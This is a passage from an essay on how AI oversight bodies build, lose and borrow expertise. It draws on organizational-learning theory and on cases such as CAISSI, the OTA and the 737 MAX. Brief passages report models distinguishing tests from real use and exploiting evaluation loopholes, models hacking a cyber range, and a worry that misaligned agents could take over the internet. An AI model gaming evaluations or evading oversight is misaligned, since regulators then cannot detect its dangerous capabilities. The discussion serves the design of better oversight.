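March then let some of the facts change and compared organizations with and without turnover. Without turnover, knowledge rose and then decayed, because everyone had come to agree and nobody could correct the code when the world changed. Moderate turnover prevented this by bringing in people with different beliefs. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more realistic features to the simulation, also finds that a low rate of turnover helps. It favours using recent performance rather than seniority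 to choose who sets policy, especially when conditions change rapidly.

An AI regulator probably resembles this organization in that new recruits may know things its senior staff don't. If the senior staff had all learned that training compute largely determines what a model can do, a recruit who had worked on reasoning models might be the first to disagree. Lockheed's production process hardly changed, so a new worker had little to teach the company, and turnover mostly hurt it.

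But March's code always learns from people who are more accurate than it is, and a regulator often cannot tell who those people are. A recruit who disagrees with everyone may be wrong. Regular tests with planted flaws would give managers some evidence about whose judgement to trust. The simulation also omits the cost of training newcomers, so it does not justify a high rate of resignations. A few temporary staff exchanges with other institutions each year might bring in fresh views while keeping the people who know how everything works.

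### When looking for new methods does not pay

Posen and Levinthal (2012) show in *Chasing a Moving Target* that continuing change does not always justify spending more on finding new methods. Change quickly reduces the value of old knowledge, but it also shortens the useful life of whatever an organization discovers next.

Posen and Levinthal used a *multi-armed bandit*, a model named after a slot machine with several arms. An organization does not know how often each arm pays out. In each period it can pull the arm that seems best, which March calls exploitation, or try another and perhaps learn something, which he calls exploration. They added random shocks that change the payouts. Under some conditions, the organization did better by exploring less when the payouts changed more often.

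They also found that organizations tend to switch between options more often in a changing world, without deciding to. A shock makes the option they had favoured look worse, so its lead over the alternatives shrinks and their choices become less settled.

As an example with invented numbers, a testing team might get one useful finding a month from an established test, or take four months to build a better test that yields two a month. If conditions stay the same for a year, the new test produces 16 findings in the remaining eight months, compared with 12 from using the old test all year. If the new test becomes useless six months after work on it begins, it produces 4 findings, compared with 6 from using the old test for those six months.

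This result assumes that the established test keeps working, which is more likely for some subjects than for others. Reading incident reports, for example, should remain useful across many generations of models. The simulated organization also learns by averaging all its past results, including those from before a shock. A regulator that discarded old results when a new kind of model appeared would gain more from exploring. The result is a reason to ask how long a new test will last before building it, but it only weakly supports building no more tests.

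### Tests that models outgrow

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network that testers use to see whether a model can break in. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended range at the UK AI Security Institute. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest range unaided in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised that range.

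The institute had hardened this network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Some conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show how they would fare against a company whose security team was watching.

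The institute's result on the range was valuable because it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models' cyber risk as "Critical". But when models succeed every time, the institute can no longer use the range to tell whether the next model is more dangerous. The range lost this use even though the staff had forgotten nothing, and paying them more would not restore it. Higher pay could still help the institute replace the range, because the people who built the hardest range are probably the best candidates to build a harder one. The old range also remains useful for checking when cheaper or freely downloadable models reach the same level.

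A test can lose value before models reach the top score. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed before release. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI kept the data for its new chemistry benchmark private for this reason. Keeping the data private makes a test useful for longer, but other institutions can then learn less from it.

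### Compute thresholds and competency traps

Rules can become outdated in the same way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and a regulator can apply the rule without access to the model.

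Developers keep learning to do more with less training. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later, far below the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more and more unremarkable models as developers spend more on training. Reasoning models weaken the threshold further, although Bengio and colleagues note that more computing power for initial training still improves models.

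The AI Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Using either power requires staff who can tell which models deserve attention for reasons other than size.

Officials can also fall into a competency trap, where they keep relying on an old threshold because they are good at using it. March points out that performance depends on both a method's potential and the organization's skill with it. Suppose a compute threshold could score at most 6 for catching dangerous models, and officials use it with 90% skill, so it scores 5.4. Capability testing could score 10, but officials are only 40% skilled at it, so it scores 4. A manager who compares this year's results will choose the threshold. Officials then get more practice with the threshold and none with capability testing, even though testing would be better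 once their skill at it passed 54%.

Retention pay and courses on current models may not remove the trap, because the knowledge that causes it may be accurate. An institution could instead run the new method alongside the old one until its staff are good at the new one, and only then compare the two. Some institutions would rightly keep the threshold afterwards, because companies need to know in advance which duties apply to them, and a test of a finished model comes too late for that.

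### CAISSI and the loss of leadership

The US government's body for testing AI models has had an unstable year. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet reported on 21 July that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, would lead it temporarily (*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still unfilled on 8 November.

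A Commerce Department official told reporters that Fall's appointment had been interim from the start. If so, his departure was less surprising than it looked, but the centre had still gone most of a year without anyone who could plan far ahead.

ABC News reports departures from CAISSI but gives no number, so it is hard to say how much knowledge the centre has lost. It can still contribute to technical work. On 28 October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses, which it developed in partnership with CAISSI and tried on about 30 frontier models. The best models answered about 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognized that a question was sensitive. FedScoop reports that this was the first benchmark from a partnership announced in February 2025, 20 months earlier. At the recent pace, more than ten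 record-setting models would have appeared in that time.

The clearer loss is to people outside the centre. It used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, but suddenly stopped, and in August Congress began asking why. The centre's staff may know as much as before, but other regulators, auditors and the public can no longer learn from those findings or check them. In the 1989 learning model, this shrinks the pool of outside knowledge that everyone else draws on.

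CAISI had little authority to lose, because companies share their models with it voluntarily and it cannot block a release. Its independence is in more doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre reports informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the government could soften or suppress findings that displease the industry, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre could gain influence and also lose the freedom to publish bad news.

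More money would help with only part of this problem. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to authorize $20 million a year and establish the centre in law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Better funding could slow the loss of knowledge, and a legal mandate would make the centre harder to abolish, but neither would guarantee that it published its results.

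### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to help it understand new technology. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from both chambers oversaw the office, which produced around 750 studies on subjects from missile defence to genetics. Congress closed the OTA in September 1995 by ending its funding of about $22 million a year.

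The reports survived in public archives, but the staff found other jobs and took with them the practical knowledge of how to run an assessment. Someone who reads a report cannot easily tell how the office chose its advisers or settled a dispute between two experts. Hidalgo makes the same point about Polaroid film in a Financial Times essay. An entrepreneur bought the last factory, with its original equipment, and kept some experienced workers, but the new company still needed years to make high-quality colour film again.

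Much of what the OTA knew about the technology of 1995 would have become obsolete anyway. Its methods and its working relationships with members of Congress would have lasted longer. Critics said the office was slow and duplicated the work of others, so Congress may have lost somewhat less than the number of studies suggests.

When the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in 1995, Congress lost its own source of advice on technology, which left its members more dependent on federal agencies, lobbyists and outside experts. The closure took away no authority over companies or agencies, because the OTA had never had any, and Congress did not repeal the law that had created the office. No company or president had taken control of it. Retention pay could not have prevented the loss, because the staff had not chosen to leave. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending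 for Congress, began a trial of technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, 24 years after the closure.

### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

A regulator can keep all its legal powers and still know too little to use them well. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

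American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate to a manufacturer's employees the job of checking that a design meets safety rules. The FAA used to appoint these employees at Boeing individually, but under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose and managed them itself. By the time of the accidents, an FAA office with a few dozen staff was supervising about 1,500 of them.

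During development, Boeing increased the amount MCAS could move the horizontal tail at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA engineers responsible for the aircraft did not know about the change. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA's awareness of MCAS had been inadequate.

The FAA had never acquired much of this knowledge, so it did not strictly forget it. In the erosion model, delegation reduces the inflow of knowledge rather than raising δ. An engineer who no longer examines flight controls gets less practice and may not know what to ask about the next design. Higher pay might have kept experienced engineers at the FAA, but it would not have given them the missing information.

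The accidents also involved a loss of independence. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so the agency did not always use the knowledge it had.

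The FAA kept its authority throughout. It could have taken back any of the delegated work, and it eventually grounded the aircraft. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve each new employee a manufacturer selects to do delegated work. The law also penalizes companies that interfere with these employees' work, and it authorized money for the FAA to hire more specialists of its own.

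## Whether expertise can be borrowed from others or from AI tools

An oversight institution that can't build expertise fast enough may try to borrow it by hiring consultants, sharing experts with other regulators, taking staff on loan from industry or using AI tools. But the institution has to judge the advice it gets before acting on it, and that takes related knowledge of its own. Borrowed expertise can therefore supplement an institution's own capacity but can't wholly replace it.

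Cohen and Levinthal argue that an organization's ability to evaluate outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows. A regulator faces this problem before it receives any advice, because it has to choose an adviser. Staff who can't judge the quality of a safety case may also be unable to judge whether a consultant is competent or merely confident.

### What consultants can't supply

Cohen and Levinthal expect a firm to have limited success in buying absorptive capacity, whether by recruiting people, hiring consultants or taking over another company, when it has to combine the new knowledge with the rest of its work. Some of what it needs to know is specific to the firm, such as how its departments work together, and much of this is tacit, so people learn it only by working there. Some people need both this local knowledge and the technical knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal quote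 a 1977 defence of keeping Bell Labs inside the telephone company AT&T because its researchers had to understand both the latest technology and the telephone system's problems.

For example, a consultant could show a medical regulator that a chatbot has given worse advice since its vendor made it friendlier. But she might not know that the regulator lost its last court case because nobody had kept a copy of the version on sale. If she hadn't kept one either, the regulator's staff would have to repeat her tests before they could use the results.

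This argument is plausible, but Cohen and Levinthal's evidence for it is about new employees, who take a long time to settle in, and not about consultants. The argument also allows for outside help with self-contained jobs. A contractor can build a simulated network for testing, or count how often a chatbot gets a dose wrong, without knowing how the regulator makes decisions.

### When a judge can know less than the adviser

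People often make good use of advice they could not have worked out themselves. How much they need to know to judge it depends on who else is advising them, how often the adviser has been right before, and whether they can check the result.

Competing advisers can make up for much of a decision-maker's lack of expertise. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, used game theory to study one who gets all her information from people who want to influence her. If their interests conflict strongly enough, she may need little or no prior knowledge, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other hides. The model assumes she can verify any fact they show her, so they can leave things out but can't lie.

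An experiment with language models had a similar result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.

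An AI regulator would find it hard to reproduce those conditions. Rival developers disagree about whose model is safer, but they may all want weak rules. A regulator could pay a second team to challenge a developer's safety case, but the team could not expose an omission in records that only the developer can see.

A track record lets a regulator judge an adviser without following her reasoning, but building one takes many cases. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 70%. The weaker adviser has a 15% chance of getting at least nine of ten predictions right, but only about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 36 of 40 right. A regulator that reviews three safety cases a year would need 13 years to collect 40 results, even if it always found out who had been right. Predictions about the next model's test scores would accumulate faster, but an adviser who is good at those may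 be no better than others at foreseeing a rare disaster.

Some results are much easier to check than to produce, and computer-checked proofs are the clearest example. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack equal spheres. After years of work, a panel of referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a team of colleagues then rewrote the proof for a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. They finished in 2014, which removed most of the remaining doubt about the proof.

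Someone who trusts a proof checker does not need to follow the proof or trust its author, so it makes little difference whether the author is a famous mathematician or an AI system. She still needs to understand the statement that was proved, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless to her.

Most safety claims do not allow this kind of check. Nobody has a precise mathematical definition of "this model would not sabotage its developer", and the evidence comes from a sample of situations rather than all possible ones. Other claims fall in between:

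| Claim | How to check it | What the judge still has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| This program never reads outside its own memory | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement describes the real program |
| This model can break into this network | Repeat the attack | Whether real networks are similar |
| The next model will score above 90% on this test | Wait for the result | Whether the test matters |
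| This model would not sabotage its developer | Weigh many tests, none of them conclusive | How the developer trained and monitored the model, and what the tests missed |

It is usually easier to check that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't. One working attack proves that it can, while a hundred failed attempts may mean only that the testers were not skilled enough. Borrowed expertise should therefore be more useful for finding dangers than for certifying that a system is safe, which is often what a regulator has to decide.

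These cases weaken the argument against borrowing expertise without defeating it. A judge may need to know far less than her adviser, but she has to know which question to ask and whether the answer settles it.

### Sharing experts between regulators

A regulator too small to hire its own AI specialists could share them with others. The trade association techUK told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Britain has more than 95 regulators with very different levels of AI expertise (*Large language models*, 2023). The government had already commissioned the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to study the problem.

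Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors for *Common regulatory capacity for AI*. Many of the regulators were at an early stage with AI, and all had similar problems with skills, coordination, leadership and money. Interviewees wanted a shared vocabulary, joint training, and a survey of where AI was in use and which risks no regulator covered. Existing forums for regulators were helpful but included only some of them and lacked secure funding.

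The Alan Turing Institute proposed a common hub that regulators would join voluntarily. It would watch for new risks, train staff, build shared tools and help regulators share experts. The hub would belong to a politically independent institution with recognized expertise in AI, and the Turing Institute fits that description well.

In a 2023 white paper, the UK government acknowledged gaps at many regulators, including in their ability to absorb knowledge about AI and share it internally. But it presented a common pool of experts as only one option, alongside closer cooperation between existing regulators. That September, the Alan Turing Institute (2023) was still suggesting a pooled team, and warned that regulators had received no new money for the work.

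In February 2024, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* announced a steering committee, a team inside the technology ministry to monitor AI risks, and £10 million for regulators. The measures did not include the independent hub. A parliamentary committee quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that if 14 regulators split the £10 million, each share (about £714,000) would equal roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain. MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) describes plans to give regulators another £2.7 million.

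Four large regulators opened an "AI and Digital Hub" in April 2024, mainly to advise businesses. *Regulation isn't a roadblock* (Jones, 2025) reports that it helped 20 young companies during a one-year pilot. The DRCF, the forum through which the four regulators cooperate, reported that the pilot also improved its own understanding of new technology. This was useful to four of the best-equipped regulators but did little for the small ones that most needed help.

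The Turing study also led to a questionnaire, *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool*, which helps a regulator identify what it lacks but does not supply the missing experts. Thomas and Krook wrote in *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean for UK AI* that the institute was updating the research to create this tool. In January 2026, ministers asked 19 regulators each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI and to report on it every year, according to the UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026).

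Pooling could still work better than 19 separate efforts if each regulator kept some expertise. If each could afford two AI specialists and contributed one, the pool could cover five or six subjects with a team of three or four on each, and every regulator would still have someone who could ask its experts sensible questions. But a scandal that affected many regulators at once would overwhelm the pool. Pooled experts also can't give a regulator legal powers it lacks. Florian Ostmann of the Turing Institute told the Lords committee that some regulators have only limited powers to gather information.

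### How American agencies build expertise outside themselves

Some agencies improve the expertise around them as well as their own. *Regulatory Capacity*, a George Washington University study, found that American regulators of gene therapies and automated vehicles did this through "convening" and "seeding." The study describes this as treating absorptive capacity as a public good.

The data seem to come from *The capacity challenge* (Posch and colleagues, 2023), a collection that covers the same two cases. Researchers held 33 interviews with regulators, company leaders, scientists, consultants and lawyers, 19 about gene editing and 14 about vehicles. Well-funded agencies invested in expertise much as firms do. Those that lacked money or struggled to recruit found other ways to strengthen their technical capacity, and some preferred these because building it in-house would take too long. The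 researchers concluded that in many cases agencies understood the technology as well as the companies did.

The FDA's grants for meetings on drug policy are an example of convening, though not one from the study. According to a grant record on Grantome, the agency sought applicants to bring together the public and others with an interest in drug development, review and safety monitoring. An AI regulator could similarly bring hospitals together to compare their chatbots' errors, or pay a university laboratory to develop tests. It would then have more people to consult or recruit, and more outsiders who could point out its mistakes.

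Interviews are weak evidence that agencies kept up with industry. Some interviewees were found through others, and people tend to think well of organizations they have worked for. The FDA is also an unusually favourable case. Keller and Taymor (2019), in *Public Sector Technical Capacity*, call it a likely "best-case" because of its long history and support in Congress. They found that its earlier work on gene therapies gave it an adequate foundation for gene editing, which suggests that its outside contacts were useful partly because it already had its own expertise.

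Posch and colleagues add that companies often support agencies whose approval they need to enter a market. Most AI developers can sell a model without anyone's approval, so they have less reason to want an expert regulator.

### Staff on loan from industry

In a *secondment*, an employee of one organization works temporarily for another. Britain and Singapore use secondments to bring private-sector staff into government, and Canada plans to bring in 50 outside leaders from fields including technology and finance. This may be the quickest way for an AI regulator to get someone who has trained a frontier model, but that person will probably return to a company the regulator oversees.

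The evidence on industry influence is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, presumably because toughness showed competence. But he also cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their last year in office. These studies cover regulators who move to industry. Someone on loan from a company may feel its influence more strongly because she already has a job to go back to.

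Companies can influence officials without a corrupt bargain, because officials may come to see industry staff as colleagues or rely on whatever information a company chooses to give them. Advisory panels carry similar risks. Von Knebel describes an EU expert group on AI ethics that had four ethicists among its 52 members. The group removed proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and critics accused it of "ethics washing".

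Von Knebel also warns that temporary experts can make a regulator more dependent if their knowledge leaves with them. To guard against this, the regulator could pair each expert with a permanent employee, who has to run the new test alone before the loan ends. It could also keep borrowed experts off cases involving their employers, and borrow from universities and other regulators as well as developers.

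### AI tools as learners

Cohen and Levinthal assumed that only people learn on an organization's behalf. Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, argues that AI has made this assumption outdated. People learn by linking new ideas to old ones. AI systems instead find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, which gives a firm a second way to absorb knowledge.

Pedota reviewed earlier research and interviewed experts at eight firms built around AI. He concludes that these firms have to gather data as well as search for knowledge, and that their accumulated data becomes a resource like other prior knowledge. They also need to be able to choose, adjust and interpret AI systems. He calls human and artificial thinking working together "cognitive duality". The study develops a theory rather than testing one, and firms built around AI are probably much better at using it than a typical regulator.

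On this account, an organization still needs some prior knowledge to use AI tools well. AI overseers have an advantage over inspectors in other fields, such as water, because they learn more about their own subject by using these tools. For example, a tester who uses a model every day to search incident reports also learns how that model fails.

The 1989 learning model gives a rough idea of which institutions would gain most from AI tools. Suppose an AI tool explains technical papers well enough to cut their difficulty, β, from 20 to 10. With the simple formula for γ and an outside pool of 100 units, an institution with 30 units of its own investigation would raise its yearly gain in knowledge, z, from 90 to 105. One with 5 units would go from 25 to about 38, a much larger proportional gain. An institution with no investigation of its own would still learn nothing, which seems too harsh,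 since a beginner can learn something from a good explanation. The example also assumes that the tool's explanations are correct, and the institution with 5 units is less able to check this.

Financial supervisors have been slow to adopt AI tools. The best recent evidence is a survey in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The survey found that financial institutions were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. Only two in ten supervisors reported advanced use, 24% collected data on how the industry used AI, and 43% had no plans to start collecting it within two years.

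The lack of data may matter more than the lack of tools, because software can't find patterns in reports that nobody collects. S&P Global also names data problems as the main obstacle, along with supervisors' concern for accuracy and accountability. In *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper, Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) note that many supervisors still collect data by email. They think AI can do much of the routine gathering and cross-checking of data, which would free supervisors to use their judgement, and they expect people to keep making the critical decisions.

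Faster tools may move the delay to the people who check their output, as happened at the software company where the number of code changes grew faster than the number of reviewers. If a regulator's AI tools suggested ten possible flaws in every safety case, the regulator would need people to check which ones were real.

AI tools should help most with missing expertise where staff can easily check the output. An official can read a relevant passage that a model finds in a 400-page safety case, and testers can run an attack that a model writes to see whether it gets past a safeguard. But judging a model's conclusion that the safety case has no serious flaws requires someone who knows the subject well.

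### When the tools share the flaws of the systems

The best AI tools come from the companies that AI regulators oversee, so a tool may overlook the same things as the system it is checking. For instance, a model that doesn't recognize a certain kind of harmful request will probably leave it out when writing test questions for its successor. The successor then passes the test and appears safe.

Suppose that an official and an AI tool each review 100 flawed safety cases, and each misses the flaw in 20. How many get past both depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ. If p is the chance that either one misses a flaw, the chance that both do is:

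p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the official's errors and the tool's are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 4 flawed cases get past both. At ρ = 0.5, 12 do. At ρ = 1, all 20 do, so the tool adds nothing. An official who relies on the tool's summary instead of reading the case herself raises ρ, because she becomes more likely to miss the same flaws as the tool.

Using a second model may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they were from different companies. The study used test questions rather than safety cases, but the results suggest that approval from three models is worth much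 less than three independent opinions.

A regulator can estimate how strongly its staff's errors correlate with those of its AI tools by giving each the same planted flaws separately and comparing what they miss. It should also have officials write down their view of a case before they see the tool's. A model with downloadable weights that the regulator runs on its own computers would be a useful second reader even if it were somewhat weaker, because the developer under review could not change it and the regulator would not have to send one company's secrets to another.

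## Whether oversight capacity can be built ahead of need

New staff take years to settle in, and borrowed experts are of limited use to an institution that can't judge their advice. An oversight institution could avoid both problems by building its own expertise before it needs it. This makes sense only if building that expertise takes longer than the warning will last, what staff learn now remains useful, officials can foresee roughly what they will need, and someone pays before any harm is visible.

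An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a government could set up a team now to test for a dangerous kind of AI system that may appear in two years. The team costs 10 a year and takes two years to become useful. If the government waits until the system appears, it will lose 100 a year for the two years it spends catching up. After that it pays for a team either way. Starting early therefore costs an extra 20 and averts a loss of 200 if the need arises. If p is the probability of the need and s is the share of the team's knowledge that is still useful by then, starting early pays when:

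200 × s × p > 20

| Share still useful (s) | Starting early pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 100%, so never |

The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the danger would cost 10,000 a year instead of 100, the threshold for knowledge that stays fully useful falls to 0.1%. Almost any imaginable catastrophe would then justify a team, and a government can't afford a team for each. It would have to compare dangers by how much loss each unit of spending is likely to avert, which requires estimates of p and s that nobody can make precisely.

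### How long the warning lasts

A particular capability can arrive with very little warning. The UK AI Security Institute's small test network was first beaten in April 2026, and eight months later two models were reported to have beaten the institute's hardest one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worried that AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. This was one executive's worry, not a measured forecast. But if the usual estimate that new hires take two years to settle in is right, testers a regulator hired on the day he published would not be fully part of the organization until September 2028.

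Vague warnings arrive much earlier than specific ones. Security researchers were discussing automated hacking long before 2026, and a specialist could have started preparing then. A finance ministry usually wants more specific evidence before it provides money, and that evidence may arrive years after experts start to worry.

Oversight institutions can wait for that evidence before acquiring computing power, but they have to start developing experienced staff and working routines earlier. Legal powers can take even longer to obtain. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. The premise about warning time therefore holds best for staff and legal powers.

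### General and specific capacity

Capacity is *general* if an institution can use it on many models and threats, and *specific* if it serves only one. Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest test network, is specific. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50.

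The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The five months of work still produced a valuable comparison, because the previous generation's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed the test every time. But if the institute had built the same network two years before it was needed, it would probably have had to guess what a well-defended network and a capable attacker would look like, and s would have been low.

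| Capacity | What can end its usefulness | Reason to build it early |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff (general) | Resignations, or new methods that they don't learn | They take years to develop |
| Legal right to see models and records (general) | Repeal, or systems that the law doesn't cover | Legislation takes years |
| Access by agreement (general) | A company changes its mind | Companies may need time to trust the institution |
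| Computing power (general) | Newer hardware | Little, if the institution can rent it |
| Procedures for review and decision (general) | A change in the law or in the kind of system | Staff need practice with them |
| Test for one threat (specific) | The next generation of models | Little, unless the threat is close |

General oversight capacity usually lasts longer than tools built for specific models, but not always. A company could end a voluntary agreement at any time, while an outdated test can still show when cheaper models catch up with the ones it was designed for.

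An institution also can't build general capacity without doing specific work, because people learn to design tests by designing particular ones. The staff who built Zero Energy presumably learned skills that will help them build its replacement. A government that paid only for general skills, and postponed every test until a threat was certain, might end up with staff who had read about testing but never done any. It seems better to build a few specific tests early as practice, and to expect most of them to go out of date.

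### Collingridge's dilemma

The hardest premise to defend is that officials can foresee what they will need. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained the difficulty, now called *Collingridge's dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that control is slow and expensive.

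One of his examples is a British royal commission that studied the motor car in the first decade of the twentieth century and considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. Dust was a real nuisance that officials could do something about, but a team of dust experts would have been little help with traffic deaths, air pollution or cities that people could no longer cross on foot.

Amodei similarly argues that slowing down AI development made little sense in 2023, because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about later models would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

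If he is right, much of what an oversight body learned about models in 2023 had a low s. But his argument concerns research on making models safe. An oversight body can also spend its early years recruiting, getting access to models and finding out which of its own procedures fail, and it doesn't need a dangerous model for any of this.

Preparing also requires less foresight than regulating. A legislator who wants to ban a harmful use has to describe it, whereas someone setting up a testing team needs only a rough idea of what the team will test. For example, it was easier to predict that models would get better at hacking than that making them friendlier would worsen their medical advice. Collingridge himself recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. A government can reassign a tester far more easily than repeal a law, although a security specialist would still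 need considerable training to judge a biological threat.

### The 1994 model of early investment

Officials may also foresee more once they have started building capacity. In *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm*, Cohen and Levinthal (1994) argue that absorptive capacity helps a firm predict future technology as well as exploit it. They use a mathematical model to study how much a firm should invest in that capacity. They first examine how a monopolist's earlier investment affects its later investment and what difference uncertainty makes, then how a competitor's entry changes an established firm's behavior.

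A small change to the testing-team example, which is much simpler than their model, shows why better prediction is valuable. Suppose that after one year the team forecasts whether the dangerous system is coming, and the government closes the team if the forecast is no. Let a be the chance that the forecast is right, whichever way it goes, and assume that a team closed after one year averts nothing. If all the team's knowledge stays useful, starting early and following the forecast pays when:

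200ap > 10 + 10[ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)]

The left side is the expected loss averted. The right side is the cost of the first year plus the cost of the second year multiplied by the chance that the forecast is yes. If the forecast is always right, starting early is worthwhile when p is above 5.3%, compared with 10% for a government that commits to both years. At 80% accuracy the threshold is 7.8%. At 60% the forecast is too unreliable to follow, so the threshold stays at 10%.

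The same example shows how investment can depend on an organization's initial beliefs. Officials who believe that p is 4% will not set up a team even if its forecast would be perfect, so they never receive the forecast that could have changed their minds. If the true probability is 30%, they give up an expected benefit of at least 40, because even a team that ignored its forecast would avert an expected loss of 60 at a cost of 20.

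Joglekar, Bohl and Hamburg (1997), in *Comments on "Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm"*, praised the idea but disputed the model. They said it omitted a firm's ability to defend itself against an outside technology. Without that, they argued, the model may explain why firms innovate but not why they build absorptive capacity. They also thought the profit function was inconsistent with the sophisticated way the model assumes the firm assesses probabilities, and that such problems cast serious doubt on the findings.

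In their *Reply to "Comments on 'Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm'"*, Cohen and Levinthal defended starting with a monopolist, arguing that it shows how investment in technical ability depends on the past. They answered an objection to their treatment of competition by saying that the first firm to move could be a start-up. They admitted that some of their notation could have been clearer but maintained that the analysis was correct. They also wrote that the critics' own way of updating probabilities had the same qualitative properties as theirs, and that the critics had never shown it would change the results.

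That last point answers the complaint about probabilities well. The objection about defence matters more for oversight, because an oversight institution benefits from its knowledge mostly by averting losses. A model in which the benefit is mainly profit from a new technology could badly understate how much a regulator should invest. The dispute was about the logic of a model, so neither side's argument is evidence that organizations that invest early predict better.

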